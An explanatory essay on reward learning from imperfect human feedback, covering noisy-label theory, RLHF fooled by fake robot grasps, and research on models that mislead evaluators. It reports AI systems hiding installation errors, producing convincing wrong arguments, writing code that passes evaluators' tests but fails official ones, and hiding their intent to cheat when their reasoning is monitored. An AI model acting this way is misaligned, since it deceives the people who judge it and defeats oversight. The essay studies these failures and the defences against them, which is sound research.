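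Asking the judge causes the problem here. The judge approves the fake grasp, which eliminates the correct rule, much as Aldo's mistaken yes to a cold, rainy day did. Every rule that still fits the labels now accepts fake grasps, so a unanimous vote accepts them too, and the most specific hypothesis has to include them. Nothing in the labels would lead a pessimistic reward model that fits them to score fake grasps low.

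### Random mistakes cancel out

Some wrong labels do little harm. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagine a customs official learning to recognise smugglers. Officers search every traveller and tell the official who was smuggling. Occasionally they miss something or blame a traveller for goods someone else hid in the luggage. Since even one such error can leave no rule that fits every label, Angluin and Laird choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

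Suppose each label has the same independent probability η of being wrong, and a rule is wrong about a share d of travellers. The rule disagrees with a label when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

For the correct rule, d is zero, so it disagrees with the labels at rate η. If η is below one half, every other rule disagrees more often, and the difference will show up with enough labels. If η is exactly one half, every rule disagrees with half the labels, so the labels contain no information about which rule is correct.

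If a share η of the labels are wrong and the learner chooses among |H| rules, 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) labels are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the chosen rule errs on at most a share ε of cases. For a million rules, 169 perfect labels gave 95 per cent confidence of at most one error in ten cases. The same guarantee takes about 9,700 labels if a fifth of them are wrong, and about 350,000 if 45 per cent are wrong.

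Asking several judges and taking the majority answer uses the same principle. The table gives the chance that the majority is wrong if the judges err independently.

| Chance that each judge is wrong | 1 judge | 3 judges | 11 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 1.2% | almost 0 |
| 45% | 45% | 43% | 37% | 16% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |

The last row applies to cases that fool most people, where adding judges makes a wrong verdict more likely. Judges who watch the same video also make the same mistakes, as do reward models trained on the same labels, so in practice voting would help less than it does in the first two rows.

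A low average error rate isn't enough either. Suppose people label 95 per cent of the clips correctly, but the other 5 per cent are fake grasps that everybody approves. The rule "looks as if it is holding the object" fits all the labels, while "is holding the object" fits only 95 per cent of them, so the method of fewest disagreements selects the wrong rule.

Angluin and Laird's model also assumes that each case has one right label, but people can disagree because a sentence is ambiguous or because they read an emotion differently. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict the whole spread of annotators' answers. On a test of logical inference with 100 annotations per item, the distance between its predictions and the annotators' answers was 0.181, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.477 after training on majority labels and 0.375 without either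 kind of training, so majority labels had made the model worse at representing disagreement. The new method was also better at predicting the majority answer. It can't correct a shared mistake, so if 95 people in 100 approve of a fake grasp, the model learns to predict 95 per cent approval.

### Mistakes in the worst places

Learners tolerate far fewer errors if an adversary chooses them. Kearns and Li prove in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that a learner can be right in a share 1 − ε of cases only if the rate of malicious errors is below ε/(1 + ε). For 90 per cent accuracy, the limit is about 9 per cent.

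Their argument applies to burritos. Suppose a teacher wants beef burritos and one other kind, either bean or fish, and the learner sees 110 accepted examples: 90 beef, ten bean and ten fish. An adversary planted the ten fish burritos if the teacher wants bean, or the ten bean burritos if the teacher wants fish. The adversary can rig the rejected examples in the same way. The data are identical in both cases, so the learner has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it rejects a tenth of the burritos the teacher wants. More data in the same proportions would not help.

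The limit on wrong labels is much stricter for a learner that uses only positive examples, as Find-S does to find the narrowest rule. For rules that join conditions on n yes-or-no features with "and", Kearns and Li show that the rate of wrong labels must be below ε/(n − 1), where ε is the error rate allowed in the learned rule, even if the mistakes are random. With 41 features and a target of 90 per cent accuracy, fewer than one positive label in 400 can be wrong. A learner that also uses negative examples can tolerate random errors at any rate below one half.

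*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two adversaries. A malicious adversary can corrupt a random selection of examples, while a nasty one sees all the examples and chooses which to corrupt. With unlimited computation, a learner that chooses the best-fitting rule tolerates both kinds of noise about equally well. Fast algorithms do too if they have to work for every distribution of examples. But if the distribution is fixed, they may tolerate far less nasty noise than malicious noise, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. Fake grasps look more like nasty noise, because the wrong labels all fall on one kind of example.

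### What the judge cannot see

Nobody set out to corrupt the labels for the robot hand. The judges had only part of the information. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), gives a mathematical account of RLHF in this situation. The system sees the full sequence of events, s, but has to learn the true value of that sequence, G(s), from an evaluator's answers. The evaluator sees only an observation, o, and forms a belief B(s|o) about which sequence produced it. To the evaluator, the observation is therefore worth

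V(o) = Σ B(s|o) G(s)

where the sum runs over all sequences. The evaluator compares two observations by the Bradley-Terry formula, with V as the score. Standard RLHF takes these answers as judgements of the events themselves, so it learns how good a sequence looks and trains the system to maximise that.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software called CUDA and the user sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose installation works half the time, and a success is worth 6, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −4 and skipping the installation 0. Suppose also that when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure.

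| What the agent does | True value | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.4 |
| Installs openly | 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1 | 2.8 |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. If the user thought the chance of a hidden failure was 60 per cent, hiding errors would appear to be worth only 1.8, and the agent would learn to install with errors visible.

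Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent looks better than it would under the best policy, and the user overestimates it more. The opposite problem is overjustification, where the agent gives up some real value to stop the user underestimating it. For example, a successful installation of another package leaves nothing in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which annoys the user. A suspicious user may take an empty log to mean that the agent did nothing, so the agent learns to turn on detailed logging. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting justifying last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

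They prove that if observations are deterministic, and RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy shows at least one of these two faults. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The policy that RLHF prefers looks better to human evaluators than the best policy but is actually worse. The evaluators must therefore either overestimate it more than they overestimate the best policy, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is called overjustification.

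The true objective, G, can sometimes still be recovered if the learner knows exactly what the evaluator believes after each observation. Another objective then fits all the answers if it differs from G by a constant plus some function D whose average is zero under every one of those beliefs. Like G, D must be a sum of rewards for individual states. If the only such D is zero, the answers determine the objective up to a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. This is true of the example with the long log but not of CUDA, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors. The answers there determine only an average of the values of succeeding with and without hiding errors, so an objective that gives a huge reward for hiding errors and succeeding also fits them.

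Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of the two examples, with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four. A learner that accounted for what the evaluator had seen found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because the objective was still ambiguous.

A similar correction would let conservative inference work for the robot hand. If the learner knows that judges can't see depth, their approval of a fake grasp no longer rules out "is holding the object", since people who wanted that would have given the same answer. Both that rule and "looks like it is holding the object" remain possible. A cautious robot would then try to satisfy both by really holding the object in full view of the camera. Lang and colleagues suggest research on learners that act conservatively among the objectives that fit the feedback.

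### Work that is too hard to judge

Sometimes all the evidence is available but people can't assess it in the time they have. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 people to judge answers about long passages and ten students to judge computer programs. The readers saw the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from small language models before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

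| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up being wrong more than half the time. If errors this frequent were random, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels would favour the opposite of the right rule.

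The programming students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. The trained reading model was better at making up convincing evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of its programs passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones, compared with 58.3 per cent for the original model's program.

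The cause is less clear. Training on the programming task used no human labels. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest official tests, which they chose to imitate the simple tests people had written in a pilot study. The people who provided labels for the first reading task had no time limit, so haste can't fully explain the result there, and the reward model's own errors may have contributed. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem rather than reinforcement learning itself.

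### Mistake or preference?

Correcting for human error requires a way to recognise it. A judge who approves of a fake grasp may want the robot to hold the object but misjudge the depth. Or she may only want the hand to look as if it is holding the object, and judge that correctly. Her choices fit both explanations, and the second is simpler because it doesn't have to explain how she misjudges depth.

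Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. For any reward and any behaviour, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. An observer who can predict everything a person will do therefore can't tell from the behaviour alone what the person wants.

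In most no-free-lunch problems, a preference for simple explanations helps. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that here it favours absurd ones:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants the opposite and always takes the worst available action.

Each of these explanations takes hardly more information to specify than the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation needs more, because it also has to specify people's biases, such as how far the last digits of their social security number affect what they will pay for chocolate. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to an explanation's length, so "wants this and pursues it fairly well" is about as simple as "wants the opposite and pursues it badly". Pessimism can't help a learner that treats all these explanations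 as possible, because the set includes the opposite of every reward in it.

One objection is that simplicity depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argue, but don't prove, that realistic explanations are complex.

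Another objection is that people work out what others want all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people can do this because they share "normative assumptions" about what counts as sensible behaviour, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions will be enough. One method they mention as promising starts by assuming people are nearly rational and then learns how they depart from rationality.

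Asking people what they want doesn't completely avoid the problem, since a learner still has to assume that they mean what they say. For labels, though, that assumption is fairly mild. If judges are told to choose the clip closer to a real grasp, a designer can reasonably assume that they are trying to. A judge who approves a fake grasp has then made a mistake, though the designer still has to find out that the grasp was fake.

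### Too little attention

Judges can also miss something that they could have seen and understood. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds attention to the Bradley-Terry formula. If Δ is the difference in value that a person would find after careful thought, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first answer is

a + bΔ

Here b measures how much attention the comparison gets, and a is a bias, such as a preference for a familiar format. Without bias, people paying full attention (b = 1) choose the better answer 52.5 per cent of the time when the difference is only 0.1. The rate is the same when the difference is 2 but b is only 0.05. A standard reward model treats both pairs as near-ties, although the second may involve a serious flaw that is hard to notice.

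Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people judge each pair correctly. Suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. People prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent of the time, and B to C 88 per cent of the time, because C's faults are obvious next to B. A reward model trained on equal numbers of all three comparisons ranks B above A. More labels of the same kind only increase the statistical confidence in this wrong order. In general, if attention falls to a tenth of its former level, finding out which of two answers is better takes about 100 times as many labels.

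Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, no set of scores could reproduce 4.2 per cent of the pattern, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected by chance (p = 0.008). The effect is small, and it could also arise from combining votes on different prompts by people with different tastes.

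Xing suggests recording how long people take to answer. In one experiment, 25 people judging the angles of bars took 2.2 seconds on average when the options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The choice alone revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. But someone who doesn't suspect a hidden flaw may answer quickly, so response times probably wouldn't help find errors that nobody noticed.

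### When the learner chooses what people judge

The results on random errors assume that the learner has no effect on which labels are wrong, but in RLHF the learner produces the behaviour that people judge. Suppose that early in training, one attempt in 100 is a real grasp, five are convincing fakes and 94 are obvious failures. Judges who fall for every fake are still right 95 per cent of the time. If the robot then learns to repeat what they approved, in the same proportions, five out of six attempts are fakes, and the same judges' error rate rises from 5 per cent to 83 per cent, well above one half.

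A pilot study at the start of training would therefore give a misleading estimate of how reliable the labels are. Developers need to recheck the labels as the system changes, using better information than the ordinary judges have.

Penalising visible bad behaviour may also teach a system to hide it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when its written reasoning showed that it meant to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but hid its intent. Anyone who judged it by its written reasoning would have seen an improvement that was at least partly false. The researchers recommend against putting such pressure on a model's written reasoning.

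### Giving judges more to go on

OpenAI addressed the robot hand problem by adding thick white lines to the video, which made depth easier to judge. This is the most direct kind of fix, but it works only if somebody has already noticed what the human evaluators are misjudging.

A more general approach is to give a second AI system the whole record of events. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a monitor that reads everything an agent did and reports any deception. A separate verifier checks the report and gives the monitor c points for correctly exposing deception, none for correctly finding no problem, and −c for anything else. The agent loses reward in proportion to the monitor's score. The monitor keeps training alongside the agent, so the agent can't simply learn the weaknesses of a fixed monitor.

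If the verifier is perfect and the penalty outweighs what the agent can gain by deceiving, honest behaviour is the only stable outcome. The correct scores for right and wrong reports differ by at least c, so an imperfect verifier still ranks them in the right order if its average score for any report is within c/2 of the correct one. A similar guarantee then holds, provided the penalty is large enough. In tests on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method raised the rate of completing tasks without deception by up to 39.8 per cent over the best alternative. It still worked when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent. But the verifier is a language model, so developers need to know whether they can trust its labels. The record must also contain evidence of the deception.

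AI systems can help human judges, for instance by dividing a task into smaller parts, writing tests, criticising an answer or debating it with another model. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of these methods don't test them on errors that mislead people. Their own experiment shows why such tests matter. A detector that reads a model's internal activity scored 99.3 out of 100 (chance is 50) on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but a similar detector did little better than chance on models that had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF.

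Lang and colleagues propose modelling what judges saw, which requires knowing what the judges believe about what they didn't see. If the answers leave no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the learned objective. But beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complicated environment. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only people's expectations about the features that matter to them. According to Li, Liu and colleagues, methods that need a designer to specify the possible beliefs in advance don't extend to the open-ended work of language-model agents.

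Developers could instead collect labels only where people are competent to give them. Christiano and colleagues let judges say that they couldn't compare two clips, so the teacher abstains instead of the learner. But a judge who mistakes a fake grasp for a real one has no reason to use that option. Wen and colleagues found that readers were fully confident in more of the wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF, so people's confidence is a poor guide to where they are competent. It would be safer to choose tasks by an outside standard, such as whether a program is short enough to test completely. The reward model must then extend what it learned from easy cases to hard ones, where it can overgeneralise even if every label is correct.

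### Asking the system what it knows

Judges wouldn't have to see everything if they could ask the system and trust its answers. Getting a system to report what it knows when people can't check is called eliciting latent knowledge. Paul Christiano and others posed this problem in 2021, and Lang and colleagues describe it as unsolved.

The simulated robot might well have information about where its hand is relative to the object. Suppose its designers train it to answer the question "Are you holding the object?", using labels from people who watch the video. The robot could answer from its information about the hand, or it could predict what a person watching the video would believe. Both ways of answering fit the labels wherever those people are right, but as soon as someone labels a fake grasp "yes", the second fits better.

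If the designers use only clips they have checked from several angles, and none shows a fake grasp, both ways of answering still fit the labels, and training may produce either. Adding a correctly labelled clip of a fake grasp would rule out one of them, but only for this trick. The robot could still learn to predict what a person with several cameras would believe, and its answers would be wrong whenever all the camera views misled that person.

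A conservative designer could train several versions of the robot to answer the question and trust their answers only when they agree. That helps only if at least one version gives answers that match its internal information, and ordinary training might not produce one. Even those answers would need translating, because the system's concepts may differ from people's.
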